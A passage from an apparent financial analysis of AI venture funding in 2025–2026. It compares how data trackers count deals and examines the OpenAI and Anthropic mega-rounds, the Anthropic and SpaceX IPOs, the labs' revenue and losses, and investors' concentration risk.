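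S&P counted the Scale deal as infrastructure, while CB Insights counted it as funding. BestHub's *How AI Took Over 2025 VC*, a summary of CB Insights data, lists Scale as the year's third-largest AI fundraiser, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Crunchbase also counted the deal as funding, at $14.3 billion, according to BingX's *AI mega-rounds reshape $50M+ funding landscape*.

| Total for 2025 | With the Scale AI deal | Without it |
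|---|---|---|
| S&P, GenAI infrastructure | $35 billion | about $20 billion |
| S&P, GenAI applications and infrastructure | about $130 billion | about $115 billion |
| Crunchbase, all AI | $211 billion | about $197 billion |
| CB Insights, all AI | $225.8 billion | $211.0 billion |

The deal is about 7% of each of Crunchbase's and CB Insights' totals, but 42% of S&P's infrastructure funding. Without it, S&P's combined total and Crunchbase's total would each be about 1.7 times the 2024 level instead of 1.9.

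Under its rules, PitchBook would probably count the deal too. It includes companies' direct investments in startups and treats a purchase as an acquisition only if the buyer gets a majority of the shares. Quid has a separate category for minority stakes. If Quid put the Scale AI deal there, the $14.8 billion is in Stanford HAI's $581.7 billion total but not in its $344.7 billion for private investment.

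Meta's purchase belongs in a funding total that measures what investors will pay for AI companies. If the total is meant to measure the cash startups have to spend, it should include only the money that stayed in the company and exclude any paid to existing owners for their shares.

### How the totals change later

Crunchbase's total for 2025 rose from $203 billion in Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025* to $211 billion in HumanX's press release, and its growth over 2024 rose from 75% to 85%. CB Insights' total for 2024 rose from $104.7 billion to about $108 billion between its Q2 and Q3 2025 reports. Both changes are small compared with S&P's revisions to its 2024 figure.

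PitchBook's 2025 US total for all industries fell from $339.4 billion in January 2026 to $320 billion in April, when NVCA (2026) reported it using PitchBook's data. Late reports of small rounds can only raise a total, so PitchBook had probably removed or reduced at least one very large deal. NVCA gives AI's share as 65.4%, the same as in January, which would lower US AI funding from $222.1 billion to about $209 billion.

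The OECD's totals can also change if its software for identifying AI companies changes. A company that didn't count as AI in one edition could then count in the next, along with all the money it had ever raised.

### Was it a record year with fewer deals?

Every tracker that published a comparison shows record AI funding in 2025, but the margins differ widely. PitchBook's US total was about twice its previous high of $109.4 billion, set in 2021. The OECD's worldwide total was $258.7 billion, only half a percent above the $257.3 billion of 2021. But venture funding across all industries was $469.3 billion by CB Insights' count, well below the $717.3 billion of 2021.

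The trackers disagree about the number of deals. CB Insights found that AI deals fell below 2024's quarterly levels in the last quarter of 2025, while venture deals in all industries fell 17% over the year. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* also describes a sharp decline in deal activity. But PitchBook counted 5,793 AI deals in the US, up from 5,278, and Quid counted 5,505 worldwide, up from 3,538.

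Quid's 56% increase is surprisingly large. Better coverage of small rounds could account for some of it, as could companies describing themselves as AI businesses for the first time. Whether the common claim that investors made fewer AI deals in 2025 is true depends on the data source.

The evidence that very large rounds dominated is much stronger. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 77% of AI funding according to Crunchbase, 79% according to CB Insights and 73% according to the OECD. The OECD also reports the median deal size, which S&P's published figures lack. The median AI deal in 2025 was $5 million, while the mean was $35.8 million.

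PitchBook-NVCA's statement that 0.05% of US deals took half of the money is probably a mistake. That share would be about eight deals averaging more than $20 billion each, and only OpenAI's round was that large. A share of 0.5%, or roughly 80 deals, would be more plausible.

### Which total to use

S&P's $130 billion is the best of these figures for generative AI as a business because it covers both the products and their suppliers, but not robots or self-driving cars. For foundation model developers, Crunchbase's $87 billion is more useful than S&P's $95 billion, which also includes application makers.

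CB Insights and PitchBook are better for measuring AI's share of venture capital, because each applies one set of rules to both AI funding and the total. PitchBook has the most detail on the US. Stanford HAI and the OECD allow comparisons between countries, though private funding figures leave out much of China's spending. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

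Growth rates are most reliable when the totals for both years come from the same publication. For example, comparing CB Insights' $225.8 billion for 2025 with Quid's $151.5 billion for 2024 would suggest growth of about 50%, but each firm's own data shows funding roughly doubling or more.

The data firms also have a commercial incentive to report large totals. CB Insights' newsletter advertises a free trial of its platform below the funding figures. HumanX's press release promotes Crunchbase's forecasting product and HumanX's own conference, where it says 27 of the companies appearing are "probable or very likely" to go public. S&P sells data too. A record total attracts attention, and a broad definition of AI makes a record easier to reach. This incentive is more likely to affect the firms' choice of headline and category than the deals they list, because customers who pay for details of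 individual deals would notice invented ones.

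## Was 2025 the peak of private funding?

Private funding did not peak in 2025. GenAI application companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the $95 billion S&P first reported for all of 2025. In July 2026, S&P judged that private funding had probably just peaked. That judgement has held so far, partly because the biggest fundraisers have begun selling shares on the stock market instead.

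James put second-quarter funding at about $70 billion across 18 deals, half as much as in the first quarter. Anthropic's $65 billion round made up 93% of the $70 billion, leaving roughly $5 billion for the other 17 deals. The remainder is imprecise because the $70 billion is rounded, but it is close to the roughly $6 billion that other companies raised in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion.

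### The main rounds and how investors paid

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | What the amount includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | January | $20 billion | — | $7.5 billion of equity, by CB Insights' count |
| Anthropic | February | $30 billion | $380 billion | Part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia promised in 2025 |
| OpenAI | February–March | $122 billion | $852 billion | Commitments, some payable in instalments |
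| Anthropic | May | $65 billion | $965 billion | $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised |

OpenAI's $122 billion round was about three times the size of its $40 billion round in 2025. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, so all the other investors together provided about a tenth.

SoftBank borrowed to pay its $30 billion share. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a $40 billion loan facility from five American and Japanese banks, signed on March 27 and due within a year. SoftBank put up no collateral, so the banks were relying on its general ability to repay.

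SoftBank repaid its bridge loans about six months early. By September it had drawn $30 billion and still owed $25.9 billion, which it decided to pay off on September 15, according to SoftBank's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). SoftBank didn't say in that notice where the money came from, so it may have replaced one debt with another. It announced its first payment to OpenAI on April 1 and its second on July 1, so OpenAI probably received none of SoftBank's $30 billion in the first quarter, when S&P counted the round.

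Anthropic's May round valued the company at about two and a half times its February valuation (Anthropic, 2026). Investors received less than 7% of the company for $65 billion, compared with nearly 8% for $30 billion three months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the May round included $15 billion of older commitments, $5 billion of which came from Amazon. Without those commitments, the round was $50 billion.

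Anthropic seems to have collected most of its money quickly. Its prospectus reports $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of the year. That is more than the $95 billion in the two rounds, though some of the $110.8 billion may have come from other deals.

### Why the first quarter doesn't add up

S&P's totals leave about $148 billion for the first quarter, but Reynolds and Struta had listed three rounds that quarter worth $170 billion: $120 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. Rounding in the second-quarter figure can't explain the gap, because the four rounds in the table add up to $237 billion, $19 billion more than S&P's total for the half-year. That total also has to include every smaller company.

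S&P didn't explain the difference in either of its July articles on the half-year total. It may have counted only the equity in xAI's round, but that would remove just $12.5 billion. It may have dropped xAI altogether because SpaceX had bought the company. That would remove $20 billion and leave less than $1 billion for all the smaller companies, which raised about $5 billion in the second quarter alone.

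Payment dates don't solve the problem either. If S&P had counted SoftBank's money when it arrived, the April payment would have to fit into the roughly $5 billion left in the second-quarter total after Anthropic's round. Even a third of SoftBank's $30 billion would exceed that.

Two adjustments together could close the gap. S&P had already counted Microsoft's and Nvidia's promise of up to $15 billion to Anthropic in its 2025 total, so it may have subtracted the part included in Anthropic's February round. It may also have left out xAI's debt. Together, these adjustments would have removed up to $27.5 billion. That would leave at least $8 billion for smaller companies if the February round included the whole $15 billion, and less if it included only part.

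This is a guess, but the comparison with 2025 doesn't depend on it.

### The share of billion-dollar rounds

Rounds of $1 billion or more made up about 41% of AI funding in 2024, 55% in 2025 and nearly 86% in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). These percentages come from a different S&P dataset, which covers all kinds of AI companies and includes OpenAI's and xAI's rounds in full.

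The billion-dollar rounds totaled $179.33 billion in the first quarter, which implies about $209 billion for all AI companies. OpenAI's round was 58% of the $209 billion. Without it, billion-dollar rounds would have made up about 66% of funding. S&P put all AI funding in 2025 at just over $200 billion, and removing OpenAI's $40 billion lowers that year's share to about 44%. Funding therefore became more concentrated even without OpenAI, though one quarter is easier to skew than a full year.

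Pension funds, universities and other institutions supply most of the money in venture capital funds. These investors, called limited partners, usually spread their money over several funds to reduce risk, but that works less well if the funds all invest in the same companies. Andreessen Horowitz joined 12 of the billion-dollar AI rounds between January 2025 and March 2026, Sequoia joined eight and Lightspeed seven.

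Darius Craton of Raymond James, who helps funds raise money, told S&P Global that a limited partner planning to put 10% of its money into something might end up with 15% or 20% in it. This can happen because fund managers decide separately and don't look at what a limited partner already owns through other funds.

Kirsten Morin, head of venture capital at HighVista Strategies, thought concentration could instead help investors because the leading companies would be the most attractive candidates for a stock-market listing or a sale. She has been right so far for Anthropic's investors. The company's valuation when it listed in November was nearly four times its February valuation, before adjusting for the new shares it had issued. But Craton's point was about risk, and one company's success doesn't reduce the losses these investors would share if AI valuations fell.

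### Why S&P expected a peak

Struta gave S&P's forecast in a July webinar. S&P Global's *GenAI companies eye public markets after record private fundraises* (2026) quotes him saying the first half was "very likely to be the peak" for GenAI in private markets, "at least for a period". He reasoned that many of these companies had already tested how much private investors could provide.

Shari Mager, who leads KPMG's US capital markets practice, said leading private companies had access to "unprecedented levels of private funding", and she didn't think a shortage of private money was the main reason to list. She said they were weighing the benefits of a listing, such as credibility and faster growth, against the flexibility of staying private.

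OpenAI's $122 billion round can support either view. It was slightly larger than the $119.5 billion that Anthropic's listing and a related share sale later raised, so private investors had matched one of the largest stock-market fundraisings ever. But three companies provided 90% of it, and SoftBank had to borrow its share. Reynolds and Struta had noted in March that the largest rounds were too expensive for traditional venture firms, which were investing in coding tools and infrastructure instead. A lab that repeatedly needs to raise $100 billion can't count on finding three such investors each time.

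### Funding after June

S&P's July articles cover funding only up to June, so the evidence for the third quarter comes from other firms, all of which report a decline.

KPMG (2026) counted a record $330.9 billion of venture investment across all industries in the first quarter of 2026, up from $128.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In July, KPMG (2026) reported $227.4 billion for the second quarter. Its third-quarter figure was $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Investment fell by almost half in two quarters but was still a third higher than in the last quarter of 2025.

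Those figures bring KPMG's total for the first nine months to about $731 billion, $20 billion below its full-year record of $750.9 billion from 2021. So 2026 will almost certainly be a record year for venture capital, even if quarterly funding peaked in the first quarter.

Venture funding totaled $159 billion in the third quarter, down 25% from the second, according to Crunchbase data reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). AI companies raised $102 billion of that, or 64%. Their share was lower than in the previous two quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

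The money was also less concentrated. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, compared with 16 in the second quarter and 14 in the first, but together they took only about a third of all funding. The largest rounds, for Databricks and Safe Superintelligence, were $5 billion each, less than a tenth of Anthropic's round in May. Companies founded since 2022 received half of the quarter's money.

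Crunchbase's AI total covers far more than S&P's application category, so application funding in the third quarter must have been well below the first quarter's $148 billion, and was probably also below the second quarter's $70 billion.

Worldwide venture funding reached $698.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). In the US, AI companies took a record 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested over the same period, according to Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026). That is about $427 billion, nearly double the $222.1 billion PitchBook counted for US AI companies in all of 2025.

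Companies outside AI had a harder time raising money. Struta said in the July webinar that investors had become very reluctant to fund traditional software and financial technology, where growth was slow and AI threatened to replace some products.

### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and lists them on a stock exchange. Trackers of private funding normally don't count money raised in an IPO.

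xAI left the private market first. SpaceX bought it for $250 billion, James reported, and went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. At its purchase price, xAI made up about a seventh of that, so SpaceX's IPO was only partly an AI listing. SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) had used their option to buy more, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

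Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after strong demand led the company to sell more shares than planned, at a higher price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the offering grew from 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each to 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The underwriters then bought another 147 million shares.

On the day after the listing, Anthropic (2026) published the final figures.

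| Shares sold at $83 | Number | Raised | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shareholders' shares | 24 million | $2.0 billion | Those shareholders |
| Non-voting shares sold to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion | |

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, more than all GenAI application companies raised privately in 2025. The seven companies in the table were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All make chips or sell cloud computing, so suppliers' money helped finance Anthropic even in a public listing.

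The sale to those seven was a private placement, meaning Anthropic chose the buyers instead of offering the shares to everyone. A tracker could reasonably count its $26 billion as private funding. The sale would then be the largest private AI deal since May, when Anthropic's round was more than twice as large.

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the IPO price, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On December 4 they rose 10.98% to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), which implies a close of about $82.79 the day before, slightly below the IPO price.

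### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI is the only one of the three labs behind the record first quarter that still raises money as a private company. It filed listing documents confidentially with the US securities regulator in June. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, but a month later Altman said it wasn't a sensible time to list. 凤凰网 reported this in *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), citing CNBC.

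OpenAI turned to private investors again in the autumn. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. By November 6, OpenAI had received the first $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, as *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) also reported.

OpenAI originally sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It reduced the plan after investors sold off AI stocks, and the full round may now reach $20 billion at most. It was also working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

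This is some evidence for Struta's view that the labs were reaching the limits of private funding, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's valuation was still 47% higher than in March. The sell-off lowered what investors would pay for any AI company, listed or not, so OpenAI might also have raised less in an IPO that month.

S&P's forecast has held through early December. Even if OpenAI's round reaches $20 billion, application companies would need to raise well over $100 billion more by the end of the year for the fourth quarter to match the first. Struta qualified the forecast with "at least for a period," so a later record would not contradict it. That record would most likely come from OpenAI, if it postpones its listing again and needs another very large round.

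## Has revenue justified the investment?

Anthropic's revenue has grown fast enough that the money it raised in 2025 looks well spent. The case for OpenAI is weaker, because its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. Both companies will need several more years of very fast growth to earn the profits that would justify their current valuations.

### What would make it a bubble?

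Evidence can test for a bubble if the word means a price too high for the company's expected profits to support. People often use it for any market that has risen a lot, but rising prices alone don't show whether there is a bubble. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, but the buyers who set the higher price could also have been wrong.

If investors will pay 25 times yearly profit for a mature company, a $1 trillion valuation requires $40 billion of profit a year, or $200 billion of revenue at a 20% profit margin. A company with $50 billion of revenue can be worth $1 trillion today only if it grows quickly, and investors will want its yearly revenue to eventually exceed $200 billion to make up for the wait.

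PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. It estimated that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less with a margin below 35%. PitchBook put the margin at roughly 44% in the second quarter, within the required range. In 2025, running Anthropic's models for customers cost 23% more than planned, and the margin fell short of the 40% the company expected, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026).

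The revenue half is much harder to check. Anthropic is likely to have revenue of about $53 billion in 2026 if it brings in around $20 billion in the fourth quarter. It would then have to grow by 60% to 70% a year for four years. That is far slower than in 2026, when revenue will have risen more than elevenfold, but few companies have sales of $345 billion.

Anthropic's November listing raised its valuation to $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, it is now about $540 billion to $700 billion in 2030, or growth of nearly 80% to 90% a year. This estimate is crude because part of the higher valuation is cash raised in the listing. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, found the price "too rich for our tastes" because so much was unknown about the size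 of the market and Anthropic's protection from competitors.

### Run-rate and reported revenue

Reported revenue is what a company earned over a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is a recent month or so of revenue scaled up to a year. If a startup sells $1 million of its product in January, $2 million in February and $3 million in March, its reported revenue for the quarter is $6 million, but its run rate at the end of March is $36 million. It will earn that much over the next year only if sales hold at March's level.

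The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was nearly $4.6 billion. The run rate is a better guide to what customers were paying in December, while the annual revenue shows how much money from sales was available to spend in 2025.

The table gives reported revenue. The first-quarter figures and OpenAI's 2025 figure are calculated from half-year totals and growth rates.

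| Quarter | Anthropic | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | — | about $3.4 billion | — |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | — | about $5.7 billion | — |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $10.0 billion | almost 50% |

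Anthropic published its third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an update to its prospectus. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. Dina (2026) compiled these reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

Anthropic's growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Its revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz blamed better models from competitors and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's own, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

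The early signs support him. Anthropic's run rate was $44 billion in mid-May, according to James, and passed $65 billion by August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). In November the company put it at $81 billion, about 19% above the average monthly pace of the third quarter. But in the same filing, it warned that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

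Run rates are also easier to get wrong. In late September, media reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, based on information given to investors. In October, the Financial Times found from documents shared with OpenAI's backers that the figure was close to $50 billion. The gap mattered because investors treat annualised revenue as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

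Revenue reported a month later shows that $70 billion was unlikely. It would have meant sales of $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, less per month than OpenAI had averaged in the spring. A figure of $50 billion would imply sales of about $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in the two earlier months, which is still a very steep rise within one quarter.

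Comparisons between the two labs are also rough because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while the other method gives $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but Anthropic's lead in revenue would be smaller if both companies used the same method.

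### How much the labs lose

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that expenses rose about 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue grew 47%.

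Anthropic gave two main causes. It spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing costs are more worrying, because Anthropic needed those machines to serve its customers and will need more if it keeps growing.

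Lower prices also hurt. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter from $10.1 billion in the second. Because revenue grew faster, the loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

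Anthropic made an adjusted profit of roughly $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, excluding share-based pay and the donation charges. On a similar measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI's investors are betting that growth will reduce its losses, while Anthropic already roughly covers its costs, at least until its larger contracts begin.

### Why Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion

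Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. When the share price rises, the right to convert becomes more valuable, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss.

A company might borrow $1 billion through notes that the lender can exchange for 10 million shares, then worth $100 each. If the share price later rises to $300, the lender can claim shares worth $3 billion. The company then lists a debt of $3 billion instead of $1 billion and reports a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Once the lender converts the notes, the debt disappears from the accounts and the lender becomes a shareholder.

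The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of a valuable company than they would if it had sold ordinary shares later at the higher price. But it doesn't show whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them, and it is largest when investors are most optimistic.

Earlier results show the same effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from non-cash charges of this kind. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion and an accounting charge of $94 billion for the first nine months. The third-quarter charge was therefore about $22 billion, nearly all of that quarter's loss.

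Amazon holds many of these notes. It invested $8.0 billion in them between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A rise in Anthropic's valuation can therefore appear as a loss in Anthropic's accounts and a gain in Amazon's.

Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable because its cash flow in the first half was positive, at $3.9 billion. He also noted that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. Since most of the money is unspent, investors have mainly paid for computing that Anthropic has promised to buy, and whether their investment was justified depends mostly on the revenue from that computing.

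### The spending still to come

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and are still growing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

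Only $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Anthropic could pay that from the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September, before counting the money from its listing.

The remaining $825 billion is harder to judge because the payments run for up to two decades. Over 19 years, they would average $43 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's current run rate. But Anthropic's largest contracts last seven to ten years, so much of the money is due sooner. If all of it were due within nine years, the average would be $92 billion a year, which is more than the current run rate.

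Anthropic has a good reason to sign such contracts, since its third-quarter loss came largely from having too little long-term capacity. When it runs short, it has to buy short-term computing at high prices or turn customers away. But if it commits to too much, it will be paying for machines that customers don't need, which looks unlikely while the company is growing fast.

S&P Global thought that mistake was more likely. In February 2026 it argued that the frontier labs' commitments were several times "even their most optimistic long-term revenue forecasts" and that revenue would probably never catch up. Its main example was OpenAI, which it estimated had committed more than $1 trillion to infrastructure over ten years, compared with annual revenue of $20 billion, "a mere 2% of that total".

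That comparison sets one year of revenue against ten years of spending. $1 trillion over ten years averages $100 billion a year, so $20 billion was about 20% of the yearly cost. S&P dated the $20 billion to early 2025, but OpenAI expected $12.7 billion for the whole year, so the figure was probably a run rate from a later date. By September 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about half of the $100 billion average yearly cost.

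S&P's underlying worry still stands. OpenAI's revenue also has to pay for researchers, offices and everything else, and half isn't enough even for the infrastructure. The claim looks too strong for Anthropic. If its annual revenue reached the $345 billion to $450 billion in PitchBook's calculation, two or three years at that level would exceed everything it has promised to spend, though it would have other costs too. The dispute is over how likely that growth is.

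### The 14 leaders of early 2024

S&P Global also looked back at 14 startups that had led generative AI two years earlier, most of them model developers. Nine had stalled and been overtaken. Of the ten that had raised the most money, three were "shadows of their former selves", having gone bankrupt, lost much of their business or lost their key staff to a larger company. Stability AI, known for its image generator, seemed to be recovering from its financial troubles.

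S&P measured progress by the change in each company's valuation, a measure it admitted was crude. A private company usually gets a new valuation only when it raises money, so a startup that was earning enough to avoid another round would also appear to have stalled. S&P said most of the other companies either hadn't raised money since or had changed strategy after failing to keep pace with the leading developers. The changes in strategy are better evidence of trouble than the lack of fundraising.

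A high failure rate doesn't prove that investors overpaid for the group. Suppose an investor had put $1 million into each of the 14 and lost everything in nine. If four of the others had returned the money and one had risen twentyfold, the investor would have $24 million from a $14 million outlay. Venture investors expect results like this. The review is stronger evidence against the idea that an early lead protects a lab, since newcomers including xAI and Perplexity had overtaken the former leaders. That matters a great deal when two companies account for three-quarters of a year's funding.

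### Are customers getting their money's worth?

Businesses are paying much more for AI than they were a year ago. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those that had left.

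OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of its revenue, according to its president, Greg Brockman. If business sales were just over half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue, they accounted for roughly three-quarters of its revenue growth. That is better evidence of demand than the 46% usage figure S&P cited in January.

Repeat purchases are reasonable evidence that buyers find a product useful, but they don't show that it raises the buyers' profits. A company may be experimenting, trying to keep up with competitors or, like Cursor, spending its own investors' money.

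By mid-2026 some large customers had begun to object to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted one critic who thought some open-source models were as good "without the price tag". Anthropic was more exposed than other labs because it depended heavily on businesses. In April it had passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp.

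James reported that some well-known technology companies had used up their annual AI budgets early. Heavy spending was mostly limited to a small share of "power users", and the median monthly spend per employee was still low. She took this as a sign of plenty of room to grow, but it could equally mean that most employees have little use for expensive models. Anthropic's later figures favour her reading, as its run rate almost doubled between mid-May and November.

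*The GenAI Divide*, published by researchers at MIT's Project NANDA in the summer of 2025, is the best-known evidence that businesses were wasting their money on generative AI, but it is now mostly of historical interest. It claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from the technology. It drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior managers and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects.

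Critics objected to the small sample and to the narrow definition of success. The 95% referred to AI tools built for a particular company or task. About 60% of organisations had considered such tools, 20% had tested them in a pilot and 5% had put them into regular use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot had succeeded, and most of the "failures" had never run one. About 40% of organisations had deployed general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. The study is poor evidence that 95% of pilots were worthless, though it does suggest that custom AI projects were difficult in early 2025.

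### Who would lose if prices fell?

A pension fund or university endowment can have more at stake in one lab than it realises. If it puts $100 million into each of three venture funds, and each fund invests a fifth of that money in Anthropic, the investor has $60 million in Anthropic. If Anthropic's valuation halves, the investor loses $30 million, the same as if it had put all $300 million into one of those funds.

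Darius Craton of Raymond James, whom S&P Global interviewed about this overlap, advised such investors to compare their fund managers' quarterly reports to see which companies appear more than once and whether the managers value the same company differently. A difference is a useful warning because a private company has no daily market price to check the valuations against. S&P's own researchers were less concerned, calling the overlap "not necessarily problematic" but worth mapping.

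Some funds are concentrated even without overlap. Cape Fear Advisors found that one closed-end fund (a fund whose shares trade between investors) had about 18% of its assets in Anthropic.

A listing such as Anthropic's helps these funds, as Kirsten Morin expected, because it lets them sell their shares on the stock market. But the buyers then take on the risk. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. That was as much as $16 billion of the $81 billion initially on sale.

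Lenders would lose too. S&P Global's February article describes loans secured on AI chips, a form of borrowing that the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda pioneered and the frontier labs later adopted. A lender can seize the chips if the borrower stops paying. But borrowers are most likely to default when demand for AI has dropped, which is also when used chips would sell for the least.

Allowing for the new shares sold since, Anthropic's stock would have to fall by more than 80% from its $83 listing price before investors in the September 2025 round lost money. Those who invested in February 2026 would lose money after a fall of about 70%, and people who bought in the listing would lose money if the stock fell at all below $83. A collapse in AI valuations could therefore leave many of the investors behind the 2025 record with a profit, while those who bought from them or after them took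 most of the loss.
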